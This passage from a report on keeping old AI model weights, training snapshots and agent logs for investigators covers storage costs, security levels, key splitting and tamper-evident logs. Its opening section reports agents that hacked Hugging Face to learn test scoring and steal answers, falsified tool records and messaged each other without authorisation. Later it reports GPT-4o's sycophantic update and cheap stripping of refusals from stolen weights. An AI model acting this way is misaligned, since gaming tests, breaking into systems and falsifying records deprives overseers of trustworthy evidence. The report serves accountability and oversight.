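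These records were enough to reconstruct the order of events. The investigators concluded that an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. They also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them and, to a much lesser extent, to steal answers. They based the conclusion about motive partly on the reasoning text, which is useful but, as Ezell and colleagues caution, does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

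The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Resets of the agents' computers had also erased parts of many transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators usually treat logs as neutral records, but some of the agents under investigation had been able to alter these.

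Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account of an incident it had taken part in.

OpenAI could examine more. Its August technical report describes a review of millions of records from earlier training and testing. Attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, but the most serious kinds rose sharply. OpenAI found this by reading records of the model's behaviour during training and did not need to test old checkpoints. It also compared the message board with past test results and found that the 22% of test tasks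 no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there.

Later experiments showed that the model's behavior depended heavily on the rest of the system. When OpenAI ran a new version of the test with the instructions and scaffolding from its commercial products, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An investigator who ran a retained model with the wrong instructions could therefore get a very misleading result.

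No outsider could check the findings about training. OpenAI set the investigation's scope at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described the investigation as covering only 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

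The investigators could not run the main model either. OpenAI had locked down its weights by 23 July, six days before it agreed terms with METR, and later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage. It told METR that its own researchers had no access. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could test the model OpenAI had kept. Investigators would need to run it again in a more secure setting to find out what the agents would have done in other circumstances. OpenAI still had the checkpoints when it reported in August, but the federal practices on preserving weights are voluntary.

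## What would retention cost?

Storing an old model costs very little compared with training one. The cost rises if a rule also covers the model's training history and conversations, and rises most if somebody must be able to run the model at short notice.

Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish the models' sizes, so the example here is Mistral Large 4. The French developer Mistral released it with downloadable weights on 5 November 2026 and reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026).

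### Storing the example model

Developers usually store each weight of a finished model in 2 bytes, so these weights take 2.1 terabytes and would fit on one large hard drive. A training snapshot is much bigger because it commonly stores each weight in 4 bytes, plus two running averages for the Adam optimizer at 4 bytes each. At 12 bytes per parameter, one snapshot takes 12.6 terabytes, and 100 snapshots take 1.26 petabytes (1,260 terabytes).

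Published sizes roughly fit this arithmetic. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) reports that a checkpoint of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, takes 329 gibibytes, which is 2 bytes per parameter. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is 14 bytes per parameter. That would fit a full snapshot plus a copy of the weights at 2 bytes each.

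Cloud companies charge much less for archive storage than for standard storage, which is meant for files in regular use, but they charge extra to read archived files. The hourly rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* come to about $0.020 a month per gibibyte (1.07 gigabytes) for standard storage and $0.0012 for archive. The table assumes these prices stay the same for ten years and leaves out fees for moving or reading files.

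| Item | Copies | Standard, 1 year | Standard, 10 years | Archive, 1 year | Archive, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (2.1 TB) | 1 | $470 | $4,700 | $28 | $280 |
| Weights (2.1 TB) | 3 | $1,400 | $14,000 | $84 | $840 |
| One training snapshot (12.6 TB) | 1 | $2,800 | $28,000 | $170 | $1,700 |
| One training snapshot (12.6 TB) | 3 | $8,400 | $84,000 | $510 | $5,100 |
| 100 training snapshots (1.26 PB) | 1 | $280,000 | $2.8 million | $17,000 | $170,000 |
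| 100 training snapshots (1.26 PB) | 3 | $840,000 | $8.4 million | $51,000 | $510,000 |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges similar amounts. Storing one copy of the 100 snapshots would cost about $300,000 a year in standard storage, at the volume rates listed by Toor of the storage company Cloudian, and about $14,000 in AWS's cheapest archive. AWS spreads each archived file across several sites within a region, so a single copy should survive a fire. Extra copies elsewhere protect against other dangers, such as a hacked account or a dispute with the provider. Sending the 100 snapshots to two more North American regions would add a one-off charge of about $47,000 at Google's rates.

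The ten-year figures are less certain. AWS (2019) launched its cheapest archive at $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, and AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* still lists that price. But Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that solid-state and hard drive prices have doubled because AI data centres are buying so many. Kovar (2026) reports in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that the storage company NetApp has raised prices on its hard-drive systems by up to 40%. If archive prices also doubled, three copies of the 100 snapshots would cost about $1 million over ten years.

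### How many snapshots developers make

Developers save snapshots mainly because computers fail. Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. After each one, a developer loses whatever it has done since the last save. Saving more often loses less work but may hold up training more. A classic formula from 1974 balances the two:

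interval ≈ √(2 × time lost per save × average time between failures)

If each save held up training for one minute, Llama 3's failure rate would call for a save about every 19 minutes.

Checkpoint intervals vary widely in practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek typically saved every five minutes on the cluster described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the Ling Team saved its trillion-parameter model every 48 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a Korean model with 102 billion parameters on 504 chips, where monitoring detected 406 bursts of checkpoint saving in 55 days, or about one every three hours.

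If the example model saved every 48 minutes for 60 days, it would produce 1,800 snapshots totalling 22.7 petabytes, ten times the storage capacity of the Korean cluster. One archive copy would cost about $300,000 a year, and three copies kept for ten years would cost about $9 million. A large laboratory could store this much data, since Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes 240 petabytes of storage for that training run.

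Developers rarely publish how many snapshots they delete. At DeepSeek's five-minute interval, the example model would produce 3.6 petabytes a day, so a developer saving that often must overwrite nearly all of them. A snapshot made for crash recovery is no longer needed for that once the next one is safely stored. Reasons to keep some longer include studying how a model develops and recovering from unstable training, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025).

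Researchers have shown that keeping and publishing many checkpoints is affordable for smaller models. The non-profit EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia family in 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI released more than 500 for each of its first OLMo models in 2024. The full set for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, takes up about 3.7 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter and costs about $800 a year in standard storage.

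Compression could reduce storage costs. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only the layers of a model that have changed enough to matter, and in tests on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters it needed about a seventeenth as much storage as another method that also saves only changes. But compression can make checkpoints less reliable as evidence. If each file records only changes since the one before, losing one file can make the later ones unusable. *BitSnap* (2025) shrinks checkpoints by dropping some numbers and rounding others, so a restored file would not match a hash of the original. A developer using such a method would have to hash the compressed files as well, and an auditor would have to accept approximations of the originals.

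### Logs and agent memory

Logs grow with use, whereas the size of the weights is fixed. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so the number of days before a system's logs outgrow its 2-byte weights is

days = P / (2 × S × T)

where P is the number of parameters, S the number of sessions a day and T the number of tokens each session adds.

If each of the insurer's 40,000 customers talked to the agent five times a year and each conversation added 10,000 tokens, the logs would grow by 8 gigabytes a year. At that rate, they would take about 260 years to outgrow the example model's weights. If each customer's memory took up 10 kilobytes and the insurer copied every customer's memory each night, six months of copies would take up 72 gigabytes. Keeping a year of logs and those copies in standard storage would cost less than $20 a year.

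Suppose, by contrast, that a large vendor's agents run 10 million sessions a day, each adding 100,000 tokens of instructions, documents, tool results and answers. The logs would grow by 4 terabytes a day. They would exceed the size of the weights in about 13 hours, one training snapshot in just over three days and 100 snapshots in 315 days. Keeping six months of logs, the minimum under the EU's future rule for high-risk systems, would cost about $160,000 a year in standard storage.

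The cost also depends on how the vendor records what the model received. An agent calls its model many times in a session, and each call normally includes the whole conversation so far. If a session makes 30 calls while its text grows to 100,000 tokens, the model receives about 1.5 million tokens. A vendor that saved every input in full would store 60 terabytes a day, and keeping six months of that data would cost about $2.4 million a year. It could avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once, with a record of how the scaffolding combined the pieces. Text also compresses well, more easily than images do. An agent that took 30 half-megabyte screenshots in a session would produce nearly 40 times as much data as the session's text.

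### Costs beyond storage

Google charges $0.05 per gibibyte to retrieve archived data and between $0.08 and $0.12 to send it over the internet to most countries. Downloading the weights once would cost about $330. Downloading all 100 snapshots would cost about $157,000, almost as much as storing one archive copy of them for ten years. An investigator could avoid more than half of that by working on computers in the same region as the archive, where Google doesn't charge for moving data.

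Fees like these surprise many customers. ITWeb's *Rising fees could undermine cloud budgets* (2026) reports a survey for the storage company Wasabi in which fees made up 50% of respondents' cloud storage bills and 49% of organisations had overspent their storage budget in 2025. Wasabi competes with the large cloud companies, so it has an interest in drawing attention to their fees.

Staff would probably cost more than storage. Employees would have to control access, check that the files are intact, answer requests from courts and regulators, and decide what data-protection law requires the company to delete. If a developer employed two engineers and a half-time lawyer for this, at a full-time rate of $300,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), it would spend $750,000 a year, about 15 times the cost of keeping three archive copies of the 100 snapshots.

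Security costs depend on who holds the copy. A developer already has to protect its current model, so adding old ones to the same store costs little. An escrow agent would have to build comparable protection from scratch, and stronger protection if it held several developers' models, because the store would then attract more capable thieves.

### Keeping the model able to run

The example model's weights must fit in the memory of the chips that run it, with room left for the text it is processing. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server has eight of these chips, for a total of 1,536 gigabytes. The model needs two servers at 2 bytes per weight, but if its weights were rounded to 1 byte each, it would fit on one with almost 500 gigabytes to spare. As a check, LLM Stats lists the previous model, Mistral Large 3, as able to run on one such server with 675 billion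 parameters at 1 byte each. An investigator should use whichever format the customers received, since a rounded copy may behave differently.

Chip rental prices vary widely, but at an assumed $5 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost about $1,900 a day. That comes to about $27,000 for a two-week investigation, or $700,000 if a developer kept them running all year. Three archive copies of the weights cost $84 a year. A law could therefore require a developer to be able to run any retained version within a few days, so that one pair of servers could run many old models in turn. AWS can take 12 to 48 hours to return a file from its cheapest archive, so a deadline of a few hours would rule that archive out.

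Renting chips later works only if suitable chips still exist. The signs so far are good. In February 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020, and had sold out of capacity on them, according to TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains*. Demand has also raised prices. AWS later increased the price of reserved Nvidia capacity by about 15%, including on the A100, the German finance site finanzen.net reported in *Amazon-Aktie*. Nobody yet knows whether a cloud company will still offer the A100, or today's chips, ten years after launch.

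Software is likely to fail sooner. A model depends on drivers and libraries that change constantly, and new chips often need new versions. When the team behind the Korean model moved to B200 servers, some of its software failed because one component did not yet support the new version of Nvidia's programming platform. A developer can archive the complete software environment with the weights for almost nothing, but should also load the model once a year and compare its answers with recorded ones. Each test would take perhaps a day of rented chips, plus the time of engineers who may not have worked on the model.

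Old models will accumulate quickly. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and plans to deprecate it on 31 October 2026, less than 11 months later (Mistral, 2025). A developer that replaced its main model every 11 months would have about ten old ones to test after ten years.

### Who would bear the burden, and what limits would change

For a frontier laboratory, even the $9 million cost of keeping every snapshot of the example model is small compared with the cost of the chips that trained it. Logs, security and a duty to keep old models running would be larger concerns.

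For a small developer, staff would cost far more than storage. Training a model with 7 billion parameters produces 100 snapshots of 84 gigabytes each, and storing one archive copy of them all costs about $110 a year. A tenth of the staff budget above would be $75,000 a year, which is several hundred times as much and could be a serious expense for a company of ten people. A small firm that only fine-tunes another developer's open model could keep its own changes and the hash of the original, provided that someone else keeps the original.

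A deployer such as the insurer has no weights to store and would pay almost nothing for disks. Its main costs would be changing its software to capture the full text sent to the model, handling erasure requests, and negotiating with its vendor for checkpoint identifiers.

An exemption by size would therefore help small developers far more than cheaper storage would. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations would exempt most of them, but it would also leave their models out of reach of later investigations, including models that screen job applicants or give medical advice.

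Sampling would mainly help the largest developers. Keeping 100 of the example model's 1,800 snapshots would cut the cost of one archive copy from $300,000 a year to $17,000, but could miss the point at which a behaviour appeared. Keeping only the 2-byte weights from all 1,800 would cost about $51,000 a year. An auditor could then test the model at every stage but could not re-run any part of the training. Hashes of all 1,800 snapshots would fit in a file smaller than a typical photograph, so a developer could record them whichever snapshots it kept.

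Time limits make little difference for a model that changes once a year, because halving a ten-year period saves $140 on one archive copy of the weights. They matter more for a model that changes every five hours, the pace of Cursor's Composer. If the example model changed that often, a year's releases would take 3.7 petabytes, and one archive copy under a five-year rule would eventually cost about $250,000 a year. Time limits matter most for logs. The vendor with 10 million sessions a day would pay six times as much to keep its logs for three years as for six months, and it would hold six times as many private conversations.

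## How could stored weights and agent records be protected?

Requiring developers to keep old models would also give thieves more copies to target, and nobody can undo a theft. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but someone who copies the weights needs only the model's design and the computing power to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), puts the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

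Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and remove most of its trained refusals with a little fine-tuning. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. A company can't disable stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, and no court could confirm that a thief had deleted every copy.

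A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of a model's weights. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding a copy the security team has forgotten, such as a backup, a researcher's temporary file or a checkpoint left over from training. Attackers stole Uber's user data this way, from database backups in a less secure environment. A retention rule could help if it made developers list all their checkpoints and delete those they had no reason to keep.

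### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by their resources and described the level of security a developer would need to stop each kind. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, and a record of who opened the files |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Storage on servers only, never laptops; control of stray copies |
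| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central stores; no more than 20 people able to make copies |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or special tamper-proof devices; eight independent layers of defence |

The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

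Laboratories don't publicly state their security level, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that some weights are still on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. Anthropic came close to stating a level in May 2025, when it announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. This is close to SL3, although Anthropic's standard excluded the most sophisticated insiders. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories, describes SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

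RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a Mistral model leaked, and the company's chief executive, who described it as an old model, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the developer, which is a concern for proposals to give copies to an outside custodian. Public cases probably understate the problem, since many of RAND's national-security interviewees said most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

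### An archive is easier to guard than a product

An archived model can be kept under restrictions that would make a product unusable, because it can stay encrypted and disconnected until someone has a reason to open it. A model in daily use is decrypted on many chips and processes queries from the public.

Limits on outgoing data are the best example. One of RAND's SL3 options lets approved staff run any code on a machine that holds the weights, as long as the machine sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. A closed model as large as Mistral Large 4 would have 2.1 terabytes of weights. RAND assumes that a thief would settle for a copy rounded to 4 bits per weight, which would be 525 gigabytes and take 150 years to send out at that rate. An investigator who asked the same machine 1,000 questions and received 1,000-token answers would need about 4 megabytes, which would take ten hours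 to send.

At SL4, hardware limits the data each protected site can output per year to a share of the weights' size, and RAND gives 5% as an example. For this model, that is 105 gigabytes a year, or roughly 800 tokens a second, which is too little for a site serving thousands of customers at once. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, partly because some expected them to severely harm legitimate use. That objection is much weaker for a model that nobody uses for months at a time.

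The limits suit an investigator who only asks the model questions. RAND notes that much of the popular software for studying a model's internals needs the full weights, so an investigator tracing a behaviour inside the network would have to work in an isolated room, with no outside connection and no devices going in or out.

Better protection costs more than the archive prices in the previous section, which were for ordinary cloud storage. There, many companies' files share the same machines. RAND's SL3 requires machines that no other organisation uses, and RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet SL4. Thiergart and colleagues would also cap the data leaving an SL5 site so tightly that large transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. A developer that kept 100 training snapshots at another site would have to send 1.26 petabytes this way.

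A thief who copied an archive might go undetected until the next annual test, whereas engineers notice problems with a live product within minutes.

### Which old versions are dangerous

Most old models lose value quickly because openly published models tend to follow the best closed ones by months. A criminal could often download something as good as a two-year-old commercial model for free. Some retained files keep their value for longer.

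A checkpoint saved before the developer taught the model to refuse dangerous requests is riskier than the released model, but by less than it first seems, because a thief can cheaply strip refusals from the released model. The difference is larger if the developer also removed knowledge before release, for example by using unlearning on a model that knew too much about making pathogens. The earlier checkpoint would still have that knowledge, and a thief couldn't necessarily restore it to the released version with $200 of fine-tuning. Unreleased models may be riskier still. OpenAI put the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face agents into restricted storage, and a rule covering "all versions" would require a developer to keep a model like that for years.

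Competitors can also learn a developer's methods from its training snapshots. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that technical know-how, unlike weights, is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An archive built for investigators would gather much of it in one place, since it would hold the snapshots, training settings, change logs and serving code. The archive might be worth more to a rival than the old model inside it. Keeping the weights and the training records in separate stores, with different staff, would reduce that risk.

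### Developer, escrow firm or government

RAND's higher security levels leave little room for an outside custodian. At SL3 no third-party service may have access to the weights, and SL4 extends this ban to all third parties. SL5 forbids keeping a backup way to recover an encryption key, so if the key is lost, the data are lost too. A retention law would require the data to stay recoverable. RAND's interviewees also warned about "break glass" access, the emergency powers that some companies give lawyers or administrators for compliance. These powers bypass the usual defences, and their holders may know little about security. An investigator's right to open an archive would be such a power.

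| Risk | Developer | Escrow firm | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Already protects its current model, but one break-in could reach both | Starts from scratch; one break-in could expose several developers' models | Has secure buildings and vetted staff, but attracts foreign intelligence services |
| Insider abuse | Staff could alter or delete evidence against their employer | Staff could sell a copy | Officials could use the model for purposes nobody agreed to |
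| Accidental loss | Fairly likely once the model earns nothing | Less likely, since storage is the firm's whole business | Depends on budgets and changing priorities |
| Insolvency | The copy may vanish or pass to a buyer | The firm may fail too | Very unlikely |

Professional custodians have a mixed record. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates told web browsers which sites were genuine, and used it to issue false ones. According to RAND, the attack exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the news, so its customers had to deal with the break-in and the insolvency at the same time. Governments have lost secrets too, as when WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools in 2017.

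Governments have an advantage in vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for laboratory employees and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas, but they leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. An escrow firm would face the same difficulty with fewer resources than a laboratory.

For most released models, the developer is probably the least bad choice for preventing theft, because it already has to guard newer and more valuable weights. But it is the worst choice if the concern is that awkward evidence will be deleted, because a hash held elsewhere can't replace a missing file. Splitting the encryption key could give outsiders some control without giving them the weights.

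### Splitting the key

Encryption makes a file unreadable without the key. The key is typically only 32 bytes, so the custodians can share control of a 2.1-terabyte file by sharing control of the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a number, such as a key, among several people so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

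In a two-of-three example with small numbers, the key is 42 and the holders are the developer (1), an escrow firm (2) and a court (3).

1. The developer picks a random number, 35.
2. Each holder's part is 42 + (holder's number × 35), keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The developer's part is 77. The escrow firm's is 112 − 101 = 11, and the court's is 147 − 101 = 46.
3. Years later the developer refuses to cooperate. The escrow firm and the court compare parts. The difference, 46 − 11, is 35, which gives them the random number.
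4. They subtract it twice from the escrow firm's part. 11 − 70 = −59, and adding 101 gives 42.

The court could not have recovered the key alone, because its part, 46, fits every possible key from 0 to 100. For example, it fits a key of 42 with a random number of 35, and a key of 10 with a random number of 12. Real systems use the same arithmetic with numbers about 77 digits long.

To compare arrangements, suppose that over ten years each holder has a 5% chance of letting a thief copy what it holds and a 5% chance of losing it. Suppose also that these events are independent and that the thief already has the encrypted file.

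| Arrangement | Thief can open the file | Nobody can open the file |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Three holders, each with the whole key | 14% | 0.01% |
| Three holders, all three parts needed | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three holders, any two parts enough | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Two-of-three does well on both counts only if the holders are independent. Three parts stored with one cloud company, or two holders subject to the same government's orders, would be much less safe than the table suggests. The scheme also doesn't protect other copies of the weights. Nor does it prevent a developer from encrypting the wrong file, so somebody would have to check the weights before they were sealed.

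It also does not protect a model in use. To run the model, the holders must rebuild the key, and the chips must decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues find that today's products fall short of what SL5 requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and makers of commercial chips do not promise that their hardware will resist physical attacks.

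A series of approved programs may also leak information that no single one of them would. RAND describes code that reads out a single weight. Running it once is harmless, but running it for every weight would reveal the whole model. Investigators would therefore need a short list of permitted operations and a supervisor to watch how they combine them.

### What the key-escrow debate teaches

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a similar escrow scheme, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authority. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and both halves would be needed to decrypt a call. Each call carried a data field that helped the police find the right key, with a short checksum to show that the field was valid. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that about one random field in 65,536 would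 pass the check. A caller could try random fields until one passed, then make a call that looked compliant but that the police could not decrypt. Few people bought the phones, and the plan was abandoned within a few years.

The argument returned in the 2010s, when American and British officials asked technology companies to keep a way into encrypted messages. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2015) replied that an access requirement would force companies to keep message keys, which modern systems delete after use so that a later theft reveals little. The requirement would make systems more complex, and so more prone to mistakes, and would create stores of keys that attract attackers. They also asked which countries' police would get access, since a company that obeyed one government would find it hard to refuse another.

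Several of these lessons apply here. An archive that allows official access is a more attractive target, and other countries would ask for the same access. A developer could also use an equivalent of Blaze's trick, depositing a file that passes a superficial check but is useless to an investigator. Running the deposited model would expose the trick.

The comparison with key escrow is weaker on scale. Key escrow would have affected billions of private conversations, and the police wanted quick access, often without the user knowing. A weights archive would cover a modest number of files from a few dozen companies, and officials might open it a few times a year with the developer's lawyers present. Nobody would have to weaken the encryption that ordinary people use. Developers also already keep their current weights, so for recent models the rule would add much less to what exists.

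Theft of model weights is worse than theft of a message key. A user can replace a stolen key and protect future messages, but a thief can keep using a stolen model indefinitely. This risk is a good reason to keep the number of archives small, but it is a weak argument against archiving models that are already obsolete.

### Logs and agent memory

The main dangers for logs and memory are that someone could alter them to hide what happened or read the personal information they contain.

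A chain of hashes makes changes visible. The insurer's system would compute a hash for each new log entry from the entry's text joined to the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

If someone later edits entry 2 to hide that the agent told a customer slow leaks were covered, h₂ and every hash after it change. But the insurer could quickly recompute the whole chain, so the chain proves little while the insurer holds all of it. If the insurer sends the latest hash to a regulator or escrow firm every evening, it can no longer alter earlier days' entries unnoticed.

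A plain chain is slow to check because the checker must go through the entries one by one. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a Merkle tree instead. The system hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, it supplies only one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The proof takes 448 bytes for 10,000 entries and would take 576 for the 200,000 conversations the insurer's agent has in a year. The insurer can also prove to a court that one customer's conversation is in the log without showing anyone else's.

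None of this helps if the agent writes its own log. In the Hugging Face case, some agents falsified tool records. In Zhang's design, the agent's actions pass through a separate program that checks whether the agent has permission, records the action and prevents the agent from editing the record. An administrator with full control of the computer could still stop the program, change the database and rebuild the tree. RAND's SL4 partly addresses this with hardware that lets logs travel only one way, to a separate network where nobody can edit them.

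Hashes also cannot reveal an event the system never recorded. In tests of his NovaFabric software, Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that it captured every expected call to a model or tool, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the test scenarios called for. An auditor would need to check what a log omits as well as whether anyone has altered it.

The contents of agent records are harder to protect. Logs hold customers' names and troubles, and sometimes passwords that an agent used. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of employees' computers with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, because a link gave access to more than intended. A store of agent records could leak in the same way. NovaFabric can remove passwords and similar secrets and attach a signed statement that it has done so. After the developer repaired its rules, it caught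 all 14 types of secret planted in a test and removed none of the nine harmless look-alikes. However, a sentence about a customer's illness is harder to detect because it lacks the recognisable format of a password.

Deleting an entry can then break the hash chain, because the erased entry no longer matches its hash. The usual solution is to store the text outside the chain and only its hash inside. Someone could still guess a short entry such as "prefers phone calls" and check the guess against the hash, so the system adds a long random value to the text before hashing it and deletes both together. The chain stays intact, and the remaining hash cannot be used to recover the text by guessing.

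For backups, the insurer could also encrypt each customer's memory under a separate key. If a customer asked for erasure, it could destroy her key, which would immediately make every old backup of her memory unreadable. It would have to store the 40,000 keys apart from the backups, because a thief who found both could read everything.

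## Does restoring a retained version undo the problem?

Restoring an earlier version usually stops a new fault from doing more harm, but it doesn't correct what the faulty version has already written, sent or paid out. It can also bring back weaknesses that the developer has since repaired.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case is OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

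OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It suspects that one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

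By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users followed later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025). Most users therefore had the faulty version for about four days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

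This case was easy in one respect because OpenAI had been running the previous version a few days earlier and still had its weights, instructions and serving software ready. The insurer, by contrast, noticed the fault six weeks after the vendor's update, by which time a vendor might have replaced its model several times.

The restored version was not free of sycophancy either. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, it said it would still have to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

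The rollback may not have removed the memories ChatGPT saved while the faulty update was live, since neither of OpenAI's accounts describes any clean-up of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the same update changed when GPT-4o saved memories about its users. OpenAI later found that a user's memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If the faulty version had encouraged a user's plan to quit her job and ChatGPT had saved that plan as a memory, the restored version could have read it.

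### GPT-4o comes back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, according to release notes quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Many users complained. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and on 12 August the company made it available by default to all paying users, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) and VentureBeat reported.

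OpenAI could therefore bring back a withdrawn model within days. But it was still selling GPT-4o to software developers and had probably never stopped running it, so this is weak evidence that a company could revive a model after five years in storage.

The episode is better evidence that users resist losing old versions. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their comments in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that may be a few hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, but business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users got 15 days. They protested again (Fortune, 2026).

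These users wanted the old version for its manner, and some may have liked it partly because it was agreeable. A regulator that ordered a return to an older version, or banned one, should expect similar protests from people whose preferences have little to do with safety.

### Other reversals in 2025 and 2026

Most of the reversals that developers have described since then involved settings, instructions or serving software, and few involved weights.

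OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. In January 2026 OpenAI lowered two of the settings for how long GPT-5.2 worked on its answers and accidentally lowered a third setting. OpenAI took 25 days to restore the third setting.

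In August and September 2025, Anthropic reversed software changes to address the infrastructure bugs mentioned earlier. According to a company notice that Willison quotes, a change to its serving software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic then restored the earlier software. It reversed another change for Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed that change for Sonnet 4, although its engineers had never reproduced the fault there. Anthropic's privacy controls had slowed the search because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations.

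In February 2025 xAI removed an instruction telling its Grok chatbot to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users had spotted the instruction because xAI lets them read Grok's instructions (Fortune, 2025).

In all these cases the companies chose on their own to return to an earlier version. Reversing the change took hours or days once they had identified it. Noticing the fault and tracing its cause took longer, and a stored copy helps with that only if somebody tests it against the current version.

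### How agents save and restore their state

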